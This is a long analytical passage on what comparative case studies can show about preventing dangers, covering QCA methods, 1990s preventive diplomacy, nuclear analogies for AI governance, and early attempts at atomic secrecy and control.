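A single case can disprove a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim that the condition makes success more likely. For example, Theda Skocpol linked foreign threat to social revolution by comparing France, Russia and China with England, Prussia and Japan, which had no such revolution. Barbara Geddes then pointed to Latin American countries where Skocpol's causes were present without a revolution, or where a revolution happened without them. Sekhon finds Geddes's evidence compelling only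 if Skocpol meant that foreign threat was necessary or sufficient, since it might only make revolution more likely. George and Bennett add that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states with no colonial past, so several of Geddes's counterexamples fell outside it.

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) applies this logic to several conditions at once. The researcher lists every combination of conditions in a "truth table" and records how the cases with each combination turned out. The table below covers three of the six case questions and ten invented cases, five of which succeeded.

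| Compliance can be checked | Few parties needed | Bearable cost | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | – |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 1 | 0 |

All five successes had compliance that others could check, so this condition looks necessary. It isn't sufficient, because one case had it and failed. Ragin (2024), the sociologist who developed QCA, measures how close a condition comes to being sufficient by its "consistency", the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. Here that is 5 out of 6, or 83%.

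Combinations of conditions match the outcomes better than single conditions do. All four cases with checkable compliance and few parties succeeded, whatever the cost. So did all three with checkable compliance and a bearable cost, whatever the number of parties. The researcher can therefore summarize the table by saying that interventions succeeded when others could check compliance and either few parties or a bearable cost made restraint easier. A researcher using Mill's method of agreement would have missed these two routes to success.

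The row for interventions with few parties, a high cost and no way to check compliance has no cases. If such an intervention would have succeeded, checking would not be necessary after all. QCA researchers call this problem limited diversity, and they disagree about what to assume for the empty rows. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, by Cooper and Glaesser, discusses the problem.

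Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so three conditions give 8 and six give 64. About ten cases can cover at most about ten of those 64, which leaves more than fifty combinations that nobody has observed.

### What ten cases can show

A pattern in ten cases may also be luck. In the invented table, checkable compliance was present in six cases, which included all five successes and one failure. If compliance had no effect, all 210 ways of choosing six cases out of ten would be equally likely. Only 5 of them include every success, because the sixth case must be one of the five failures. The chance of the pattern is therefore 5 in 210, or 2.4%.

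That looks like good evidence if the researcher had only this condition in mind from the start. With six candidate conditions, there are six chances to find such a pattern. If each is present in six cases, and they are independent of each other and of success, the chance that at least one fits all five successes is

1 − (1 − 5/210)⁶ ≈ 13%.

Real conditions tend to occur together, which lowers this figure somewhat. For instance, compliance is usually easier to check when there are few parties. But a researcher who also tries combinations of conditions gets many more chances. If each of the six conditions can be required, excluded or ignored, there are 3⁶ − 1, or 728, combinations.

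*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller 2015) argues that researchers did not widely understand this problem and that QCA alone cannot show how likely a pattern is to be chance. One remedy is to shuffle the outcomes among the cases many times and see how often an equally strong pattern appears. The 5 in 210 figure comes from counting every possible arrangement instead of shuffling. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) reports that many scholars doubt that QCA can identify random data as having no pattern.

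Scoring errors matter as much. Suppose one of the five successes later collapses and the researcher rescores it as a failure. The condition is now present in all four successes and two of the six failures. Chance produces this pattern in 15 of the 210 possible arrangements, or 7.1%. With six independent candidate conditions, the chance of at least one such pattern rises to about 36%.

The conclusion may change too. If the success that collapsed was the one that needed many parties, all four remaining successes had few parties. Two failures also had few parties, so this condition appears in as many successes and failures as checkable compliance does, and the table gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

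In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Hug accepts the method (QCA) for testing claims without exceptions on data without errors, but argues that very few research areas have theories good enough for that. Computer simulations in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* show that QCA often needs large data sets to find even a simple causal model. The benefit of adding cases is limited, though, because large data sets are harder to keep free of the errors that can mislead QCA.

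Comparing about ten cases can show that a condition isn't always necessary and can suggest which conditions deserve attention, but it can't rank six conditions by importance. We can be more confident that a condition matters if process tracing also shows that people acted because of it, for example that a government stayed within a limit because it expected inspectors to detect a violation.

### Which cases get studied

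This assumes that the ten cases are a fair sample, but such collections of cases seldom are. Researchers study famous failures far more than quiet successes, which leave little evidence. If a laboratory decides not to build something and nobody else builds it, the only record may be a few emails.

Comparing cases can make a condition look more important than it is if the condition also makes successes easier to find. Suppose half of all successful restraints involved inspection. Inspectors write reports, so researchers might hear of 80% of the inspected successes but only 20% of the others. Inspection would then be present in 80% of the successes they know about, although the true figure is 50%.

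Bruce Jentleson's collection of ten post-Cold War cases, which includes *The War in Chechnya* (1999), partly avoids this by covering successes as well as failures. Its contributors follow George's method, and some are officials with first-hand knowledge. Officials may remember quiet successes that historians have missed, but they may also view their own part in them too favorably. A study of failures alone can help explain how prevention fails, but it cannot show that the successes lacked the same faults. For AI, a researcher could ask developers which projects they abandoned because of danger and check their answers against internal documents from the time.

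### Nuclear history as an analogy for AI

Comparing AI with earlier technologies raises the further objection that they differ too much for any lesson to carry over. People disagree most about the comparison with nuclear weapons. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain to advise on AI governance. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" alongside "artificial intelligence". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists for further works.

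She kept only works that were mainly about AI, drew explicitly on nuclear experience and made recommendations for AI. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and arguments for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The 43 works therefore come from people who thought nuclear history worth using, and they show what such people use it for, but not how many others considered it and found it unhelpful.

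Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. Some deal with the early development of a powerful technology, such as nuclear weapons between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Scientists in that period already knew that a bomb was theoretically possible. Others concern international security and strategy. One of these, by Stafford and colleagues, combines an arms race model with a patent race model. In their model, spending on safety can increase risk, because developers then release less mature systems sooner.

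A third group covers international institutions and agreements, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of these works stress how hard it would be to copy the agency for software that spreads easily and changes fast. The remaining works draw lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety regulation, including accident reporting, liability, and a requirement that developers show certain risks stay below a set level. Hatz finds these works quite optimistic. One likely reason is that a government can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent.

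Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear strategy provides concepts for describing rivalry, people can learn from its failures what to avoid, and its boldest proposals make ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss. People can also learn from the differences by working out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

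Hatz's reply is convincing about concepts and warnings, but less so about causes. Learning from a nuclear policy's failure to carry over requires knowing why it worked originally, and one history is not enough to establish that. Hatz reports that scholars in her own sample make similar points. Ord notes that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about relying on a single example and a possibly biased record. Making bold ideas respectable requires even less evidence, since a proposal can widen debate even if it would never have worked.

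Differences between cases are informative once the cause of an outcome is reasonably clear, as with uranium and AI chips. Governments can control uranium partly because it is a physical material that nuclear weapons require. Advanced chips are also physical, and few companies can make them, so Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that controlling them could work in a similar way. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect. AI model weights can also leak, which has no direct equivalent in the nuclear case, and chip controls do little to contain leaked weights.

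## What did the preventive diplomacy of the 1990s show about success and failure?

David Hamburg, then president of the Carnegie Corporation, and Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, founded the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict with Yugoslavia in mind, to learn what outsiders could have done before the disaster. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Center for Preventive Action Symposium*, ten years after the commission reported, Hamburg called the commission's first meeting a total failure. He had asked each member to recall a conflict they had worked on and name something that could have made a big difference earlier. None of them could, because each had arrived decades into the conflict.

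The commission's comparative volume, Jentleson's *Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* (1999), examines that question in ten cases, according to the chapter list from the bookseller Powell's. Large-scale violence broke out in Chechnya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Croatia and Bosnia, Somalia and Rwanda. Diplomats could claim a success, at least for a time, in the other five cases, which were the Baltic states, Soviet nuclear weapons outside Russia, Macedonia, Congo and Korea. The contributors include John Maresca, a former American envoy for Nagorno-Karabakh, and James Goodby, who had negotiated for the United States over the dismantling of Soviet nuclear weapons.

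Jentleson later wrote that every case contained a specific opportunity to limit the conflict, if not to prevent it. The *Carnegie Commission Summary* (2013), from the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, similarly blames a frequent failure to act rather than a lack of knowledge. A blog post, *why negotiation doesnt work* (2006), checks Jentleson's claim against the book and finds it a little too simple. It accepts that each conflict had an early point at which diplomacy might have helped, but argues that, except in the Baltics, the people involved could not see that point as clearly as researchers did later. The chapter on Congo supports this, as it found plenty of early warning and yet "it took everyone by surprise".

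### Macedonia, Croatia and Bosnia

Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia had all belonged to the same federation, so they are easier to compare than most countries. Outsiders failed in the first two despite having warning. Jentleson notes that anyone could read the nationalist speech that Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, gave in 1987, and that intelligence services easily tracked the Yugoslav army's build-up. But the Soviet Union was breaking up at the same time, and outsiders gave it most of their attention.

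Outside governments acted only weakly in Croatia and Bosnia. They announced economic sanctions against Serbia with much fanfare but made little effort to enforce them. Once they enforced the sanctions seriously, the sanctions became a key reason Serbia accepted peace terms. The weak early enforcement is therefore a fairly convincing example of a missed opportunity, because the same measure later worked against the same government. The evidence isn't conclusive, since by then NATO had also bombed Serbia's allies in Bosnia.

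The UN sent soldiers to Macedonia before any fighting had begun there. *The Theory and Practice of Preventive Diplomacy* (2006) calls this the first UN peacekeeping operation with a mandate for preventive deployment. Nordic countries and Canada carried most of the burden. The force grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500, including more than 500 Americans, who had only low-risk duties. President Kiro Gligorov valued the Americans more as a signal to anyone who wanted to destabilise the region than for what they could do. A US warning to Serbia over Kosovo also helped Macedonia indirectly, because violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo could have drawn in Albania and spread to Macedonia's large Albanian population.

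But the republics also differed in ways other than early action. The Yugoslav army had left Macedonia peacefully in 1992, and few Serbs lived there. *Conflict in Macedonia* also credits moderate local leaders and historical factors absent elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia. It calls the outside help valuable but "not necessarily decisive", which seems about right.

The warning over Kosovo allows a closer comparison because Slobodan Milošević led Serbia both when it seemed to work and when it failed. President George H. W. Bush first gave the warning in December 1992. According to Jentleson's *Coercive Prevention* (2000), the Clinton administration repeated it but did little to reinforce it. American officials needed Milošević to accept and carry out the Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, so they kept treating Kosovo as less urgent. In effect, Milošević could trade cooperation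 over Bosnia for leniency over Kosovo.

Milošević stepped up repression in Kosovo during 1998. The Contact Group, which coordinated the main outside powers, made tough demands in March and then weakened them. The armed Kosovo Liberation Army was displacing moderate Albanian leaders, making it harder for Western governments to find a policy that would protect both communities. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999. Jentleson thinks credible threats might have prevented the war and that nobody seriously tried them. He may be right, although Milošević cared more about Kosovo, which was part of Serbia, than about Macedonia.

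### Congo and Rwanda

The Republic of the Congo, a smaller neighbour of the former Zaire, held disputed elections in 1992 and 1993. Fighting along ethnic and regional lines broke out in the capital, Brazzaville, and other cities, killing more than 1,000 people and displacing about 10,000. The army restored some order, but few people expected it to last.

The Organisation of African Unity (OAU) quickly sent Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat who had led the UN operation in Somalia, to mediate. He brought in the president of Gabon, who had family ties to both of the Congolese politicians competing for the presidency. The United States and the European Community supported the mediation without taking part in it. The politicians accepted a compromise. Michael Lund, a scholar of prevention whom Jentleson cites, attributes the success to speed, Sahnoun's skill and this outside support.

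A Canadian-Norwegian research team led by Howard Adelman and Astri Suhrke identified three openings for preventive action in Rwanda. The first came in 1989 and early 1990, when the OAU and the UN refugee agency saw that the position of Rwandan refugees, mostly Tutsis living in Uganda, was becoming more volatile. The two organizations proposed several initiatives but got little support from the United States or western Europe. On 1 October 1990, a Tutsi force, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, invaded from Uganda and started a civil war.

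The second opportunity came after the Arusha Accords of 1992–93, under which Hutu and Tutsi leaders were to share power. The United States and European governments resisted making aid conditional on respect for human rights, and did little more than issue diplomatic protests against radio broadcasts inciting hatred. The UN force that arrived to support the agreement was badly understaffed.

In January 1994 a Hutu informant told the UN force in Rwanda about plans to assassinate Tutsis and moderate Hutu politicians, and gave it the locations of many arms caches. Jentleson recounts that the force's commander, General Roméo Dallaire, asked UN headquarters for permission to search for the weapons and confiscate them. Headquarters refused because his mandate allowed him to act only jointly with the Rwandan army or police. Dallaire asked again the next month and got the same answer. The planners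 of the genocide could see that the force would not stop them.

Adelman and Suhrke place the third opening in the first week of the genocide, which began in April. A Carnegie Commission study suggests that a moderately sized force could have intervened until the last week of April, before mass killing reached the countryside. Suhrke and Bruce Jones found that the organisers decided to extend the killing partly because outsiders had not responded forcefully to the first massacres. They also found divisions within the Hutu military, so a firmer response might have gained allies there. But Dallaire could not get reinforcements, and governments then used the weakness of his force as an argument for withdrawing it.

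Speed probably helped the mediation in Congo, but the rivals there also wanted political office, which a mediator could divide between them. In Rwanda, a faction that expected to lose from any division of power was preparing mass murder, so a skilled mediator alone would probably have achieved much less. Congo is only a partial success by Jentleson's definition of prevention, since more than 1,000 people had already died.

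### Five difficulties

Jentleson lists five problems for preventive diplomacy: early warning, political will, a strategy that is both fair and firm, respect for sovereignty, and weak international institutions.

He finds that early warnings were less scarce than people usually assume. Governments had ample information about Yugoslavia, Somalia and Rwanda, including a 1989 US State Department report on why Somalis were fleeing. The difficulty was interpreting it. Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, distinguished breaking secrets, such as an enemy's code, from solving mysteries, such as whether tension between groups will turn into war. Other crises also drew attention away. Somalis were starving while the world watched Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the failed American raid in Mogadishu in October 1993 distracted officials from Rwanda.

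Burundi is good evidence that a lack of political will was a separate obstacle. People warned of a crisis there in late 1994 and early 1995, months after the genocide in neighbouring Rwanda, so nobody could call the danger unimaginable. Yet the Security Council agreed only to ask for more contingency plans.

Unwillingness to act may not be fixed, though. Polls from the Kosovo war suggest that the American public was more willing to accept casualties than politicians often assumed. In figures Jentleson collected, support for air strikes averaged about 57%. In one poll, 58% supported them even though 84% expected American casualties. These polls measured opinion about a war already under way and on the news, so they are weaker evidence of support for acting before a crisis.

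The case for a fair but firm strategy starts from a problem that the political scientist James Fearon described. Two groups may both prefer a settlement, but neither can trust the other to keep to it once the balance of power changes. An outsider can help by guaranteeing the terms, but it has to be fair, or the groups won't accept the guarantee, and firm, or they won't rely on it. In Jentleson's view, fairness does not require treating both sides alike when one is doing most of the killing.

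There is decent evidence that coercion helps. *Sending Credible Signals*, a comparison of seven Balkan cases, finds that in the most intractable conflicts NATO restored stability only after it used force and threatened the stronger party's domestic political base. Jentleson concludes that coercion is rarely enough for prevention but often necessary. His cases show that coercion often helps more clearly than they show it is necessary, since a mediator in Congo succeeded without it.

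Sovereignty was an obstacle to early intervention because most of these conflicts were inside a single state. In April 1991, when the Security Council voted on protecting Iraq's Kurds from their own government, three members voted against and two abstained, mainly because they feared setting a precedent. Before East Timor's independence referendum in August 1999, the UN did not insist that Indonesia accept a preventive force, although militias had already killed more than forty refugees at a church compound. About 10,000 militiamen were in the territory by the day of the vote, and mass violence followed. Sovereignty was not an obstacle in Macedonia because the government wanted the UN force.

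The UN was best at keeping a peace that the parties had already agreed to. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent observers to many countries, but some stayed for as little as two months, and host governments limited the size of the missions. These institutional limits are hard to separate from political will, because governments on the Security Council gave the UN forces in Bosnia and Rwanda the narrow mandates that made them look incapable.

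### Was preventive diplomacy oversold?

Stephen Stedman, an American political scientist, called preventive diplomacy "alchemy for a new world order" in *Foreign Affairs* in 1995. He argued that its supporters underestimated the difficulties and risks, and gave in to an urge to do something, anything. A government that acts on that urge may get stuck in a costly operation. It may also become too cautious to help in the next crisis, as the United States did in Rwanda after losing soldiers in Somalia.

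Lund replied in the same journal that Stedman was underrating preventive diplomacy, and his account of Congo gives an example of what it could do. Jentleson accepts that people had oversold it, but thinks dismissing it would be the opposite mistake. He also points out that waiting has risks, because violence leaves grievances that make a settlement harder, and governments that stayed out at first often have to get involved later, when they have fewer options.

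They disagree less than their language suggests. Stedman himself wrote that leaders in Somalia and Yugoslavia chose war partly because they thought outsiders were powerless to stop them, and that an early willingness to use force might have changed their minds. The remaining question is whether governments would accept the burden of using force early.

Jentleson cites estimates of what prevention would have cost outside powers and what the conflicts cost them, or would have cost them in Macedonia's case. Suppose prevention costs P, a conflict costs outsiders C, and prevention reduces the chance of conflict by r. Prevention then saves outsiders money on average if r × C exceeds P, or equivalently if r exceeds P/C.

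| Case | Prevention (P), $ billion | Conflict (C), $ billion | Reduction in risk needed to break even (P/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonia | 0.3 | 15 | 2 percentage points |
| Somalia | 1.5 | 7.3 | 21 percentage points |
| Haiti | 2.3 | 5 | 46 percentage points |
| Bosnia | 33.3 | 53.7 | 62 percentage points |

Jentleson uses these figures to argue that prevention is cheaper than waiting. His argument is very strong for Macedonia, where even a small effect would have repaid the cost. It is much weaker for Bosnia in purely financial terms. If war there was 90% likely, prevention would have had to reduce the risk to below 28% to save outsiders money. Stedman's caution about cost therefore has some force, at least for the hardest conflicts. But the calculation leaves out deaths, and saving lives is the main reason to prevent a war.

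### Removing Soviet nuclear weapons

Of the ten cases, Goodby's is the closest to intervening against a dangerous AI capability, because the diplomats wanted to limit what governments could do rather than settle a dispute. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan had about 1,400, and Belarus had 81 missiles with one warhead each. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all three promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament then held out for better terms, and the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled most of them in January 1994.

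| State | What it gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Fuel for its nuclear power stations, debt relief, American money for dismantling, security assurances |
| Kazakhstan | Warheads, missiles and some bomb-grade uranium | Payment for the uranium, money for dismantling, security assurances |
| Belarus | Warheads and missiles | Money for dismantling, security assurances |
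| Russia | Reactor fuel, debt relief and security assurances | The warheads, and its place as the only nuclear successor to the Soviet Union |
| United States | Money and security assurances | Fewer nuclear-armed states, and fewer missiles built to reach it |

The last nuclear warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. Conditions were favourable because the United States and Russia wanted the same result, few governments had to agree, and people could count missiles and watch the silos being destroyed.

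The assurances to Ukraine were the weak part of the deal. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to consult each other if questions arose, but they did not promise to defend Ukraine. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia's veto prevented any binding response from the Security Council. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions.

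Some people now see the agreement as a mistake. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had already argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to gain control of the weapons and maintain them while both Russia and the United States opposed it. This may have been possible, but it would have been slow and dangerous. The agreement achieved Washington's main goal, since Ukraine and Kazakhstan have remained without nuclear weapons. However, it did not give Ukraine the security it had been promised, and other governments may now be less willing to give up a capability in return for such promises.

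### What happened to the successes

The volume appeared in 1999, which was too early to see how several of its successes would end.

| Case | Early result | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic states | Russia withdrew its troops by 1994 without a war | All three joined NATO and the European Union in 2004 |
| Soviet nuclear weapons | The warheads left by 1996 | Ukraine and Kazakhstan still have none; Russia invaded Ukraine |
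| Macedonia | The Bosnian war did not spread there | Ethnic Albanian rebels fought the government in 2001 |
| Congo | Rivals accepted a compromise in 1993 | Civil war broke out in 1997 |
| North Korea | It froze its plutonium programme in 1994 | The agreement collapsed in 2002–03; first nuclear test in 2006 |

The UN force left Macedonia because China vetoed the renewal of its mandate in February 1999, after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. As war approached two years later, Brookings' *stop a new war before it starts* urged President George W. Bush to add 1,000 American troops to NATO's force in Kosovo. The rebels and the government reached a settlement in August 2001. The UN force might have prevented the fighting if it had stayed, but the war in neighbouring Kosovo had also changed conditions in Macedonia after the force left.

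A 1994 peace agreement in Congo prevented wider fighting at the time but may have made the later war worse. *why negotiation doesnt work* describes how some groups used the interval to strengthen themselves, while others broke up and became uncontrollable. When tension rose again in 1997, the rivals were better prepared to fight. Jentleson wrote in the volume that prevention is harder when leaders gain more from a conflict than from ending it. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to change those incentives or reduce the means of violence.

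The volume's chapter on Korea is titled "Opportunity seized". Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea closed its plutonium reactor and let inspectors monitor the site. In return, an international group would build North Korea two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and the United States would arrange deliveries of fuel oil. In late 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

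The agreement still delayed the North Korean programme. The plutonium freeze held for about eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building in 1994. But good verification of the plutonium site was not enough, because the government was also exploring another route to a bomb.

The two most durable results depended least on later decisions. Once Russia had withdrawn its troops from the Baltic states, and Ukraine had given up its warheads, reversing either step would have been slow and conspicuous. The arrangements in Macedonia, Congo and North Korea all needed somebody to keep renewing a mandate, honouring a compromise or delivering oil. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and NATO membership may also help explain why the Baltic result lasted. But a study that judges success at the end of the immediate crisis may identify what stops a crisis without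 showing what makes the result last.

### Six UN successes

Nathan, Day and colleagues wrote *Capturing UN Preventive Diplomacy Success* (2018) for the United Nations University. They examined UN efforts in Guinea, Lebanon, Malawi, Nigeria, Sudan and Yemen between 2008 and 2017. They chose only cases in which UN diplomacy had played a positive role, because they thought people understood success less well than failure. The UN's political department worked with them and gave them confidential documents and access to senior officials.

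They found six factors behind the successes:

- The parties had not yet decided on large-scale violence.
- The parties consented to the UN's involvement, sometimes after persuasion.
- Outside powers and regional organisations were united.
- The UN and its partners used their influence well, particularly through diplomacy and technical help.
- The envoy knew the conflict and had the right skills.
- The different parts of the UN cooperated.

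Without failures for comparison, nobody can tell which of these factors made the difference. Kofi Annan and Lakhdar Brahimi, two of the UN's most experienced diplomats, both served as envoys for Syria and could not stop the war, so a skilled envoy is not always enough. In a shorter article, Nathan, Day and colleagues do contrast the successes with Syria and South Sudan, where outside powers were divided. This supports the idea that unity among outside powers matters, although they did not examine those failures in as much depth as the successes.

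The first factor is also somewhat circular. Researchers usually infer what leaders had decided from their later actions, so leaders who backed down seem never to have made up their minds. Only evidence from the time, such as military orders or records of meetings, can show that the decision was still open when the diplomats arrived.

Coercion showed no clear pattern in the six cases, and the shorter article adds that it has often been counterproductive. Jentleson's view is very different, but the two studies covered different situations. All six UN cases involved parties that consented to mediation, while Jentleson's main examples of failure include leaders who expected to win by force. Threats may be more useful against such leaders.

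As with Macedonia, many others shared the credit, so Nathan and colleagues prefer to speak of the UN's contribution to a result. They think diplomacy almost certainly prevented major violence in Yemen in 2011, but they acknowledge that a terrible war began there a few years later. Their shorter article lists Yemen and South Sudan among the catastrophic failures of prevention, although their six successes include the Yemen crisis of 2011 and the southern Sudanese independence referendum.

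### What statistics can and cannot test

A larger sample that includes failures should help with some of these problems. At the Council on Foreign Relations symposium, Fen Hampson, a Canadian political scientist, reported new figures from Uppsala University. Researchers there had counted 76 low-intensity conflicts within states between 1993 and 2004, and slightly more than 3,000 attempts by outsiders to keep them from escalating or spreading, an average of about 40 per conflict. Most often, outsiders held talks with only one of the warring parties, usually the government. Preventive diplomacy was therefore common, but these figures don't measure whether it worked.

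Other researchers have compared outcomes, though mostly in conflicts where violence had already begun. Jacob Bercovitch and Jeffrey Langley studied 364 mediation attempts in 97 disputes and found that mediators succeeded less often as deaths increased. This fits the argument for acting early, but the deadliest disputes may have been harder to settle from the beginning, in which case earlier mediation would have helped less than the figures suggest.

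Jentleson cites two studies showing that civil wars rarely end in a negotiated settlement. Paul Pillar found that negotiations succeeded in 29% of wars within states and 55% of wars between states. Roy Licklider found that only 14 of 91 civil wars between 1945 and 1993 ended through negotiation. Settlements are also fragile. Hampson reported that, in the 1990s, 43% of conflicts that ended in a settlement resumed within five years, compared with 9% of those that ended in a military victory.

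That last comparison leaves out conflicts that diplomats stopped before they became wars, and it doesn't count how many people die before one side wins. Some people still take it as a reason to let wars run their course.

A proper test of early prevention would compare crises in which outsiders acted with similar crises in which they did not. This is difficult because diplomats tend to go where the danger is greatest. Suppose there are 100 mild crises, each with a 10% chance of becoming a war, and 100 severe ones, each with a 60% chance. Diplomats can reduce these chances to 5% and 45%, but they attend 20 of the mild crises and 80 of the severe ones.

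| | Mild crises | Severe crises | Expected wars per 100 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats act | 20 crises, 1 war | 80 crises, 36 wars | 37 |
| Diplomats do not act | 80 crises, 8 wars | 20 crises, 12 wars | 20 |

A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that diplomacy nearly doubles the risk of war, even though it reduces the risk in every crisis. Comparing crises of similar severity would correct the mistake, if the researcher could judge how dangerous each crisis was before anyone acted.

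## Why did early attempts to control the atomic bomb fail?

Arms control talks usually begin after both sides have weapons. Some attempts to control the atomic bomb began before anyone knew how to build one, which makes them closer to early intervention against a capability. In 1939 and 1940, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. Between 1944 and 1946, scientists and American officials tried to put atomic energy under international control.

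### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) makes an atom release two or more neutrons, those neutrons can do the same to other atoms, and the energy released grows exponentially. Szilard saw that the reaction might be used in a bomb, and in 1936 he gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he did not know which element would sustain the reaction.

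The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission, and published almost immediately. Szilard, by then in New York, realised that uranium might be the element he needed for a chain reaction. He planned to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep the idea quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the idea independently within about a week.

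Physicists could still withhold their measurements of how many neutrons fission releases, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Fermi disliked secrecy but gave in. Joliot-Curie's team refused and published articles in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939, the second of which showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April, the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of large fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission that led at once to a secret project in the war office. The French articles probably helped to start that project, although German physicists could have made the same measurement themselves.

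Szilard had more success keeping two later results secret. In one case, he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and turned to heavy water instead. Their main source of heavy water was a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. But he notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

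In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft article explaining how to turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could fuel a bomb. Szilard saw that chemists could separate plutonium from uranium, which is far easier than separating the two forms of uranium. He asked Turner to delay publication, and Turner agreed. German physicists had the same idea by July 1940, so the delay gained at most about two months against Germany. Soviet scientists learned of the idea only in 1943, from spies.

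American physicists then made secrecy more systematic. In 1940 Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee that could hold them back. But Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing and concluded from this that the United States was working on a bomb.

Secrecy also did not stop spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviet Union a summary of a secret British report on building a bomb. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet atomic programme, noted that the latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Ord cites estimates that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. He argues that AI developers with equally good security would also lose key ideas within about two years, and so cannot leave safety research until just before they build very powerful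 systems.

Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that she wanted to check the popular story that Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. Hatz reports that Grace found his success limited or ambiguous at best. Grace thinks his campaign probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

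Her verdict seems right if Szilard's aim was to keep Germany from being the only country with the bomb. That was also why he helped arrange Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939, which alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Germany never built one, but half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 had emigrated, and the government also gave the project low priority. Secrecy may have slowed the German project, but it is hard to argue that secrecy stopped it.

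### Bohr's appeals in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that secrecy would lead to an arms race. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. In the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt, Bohr proposed a full exchange of scientific information, cooperation among scientists, and some guarantee of common security (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). He did not say who would inspect whom, or what would happen to existing bombs and factories.

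Churchill dismissed Bohr's idea and considered him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that only Churchill stood in the way. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt learned little from meeting Bohr except that he might be a security risk. Their account is more convincing because in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the project secret and have Bohr's activities investigated.

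### The plans of 1946

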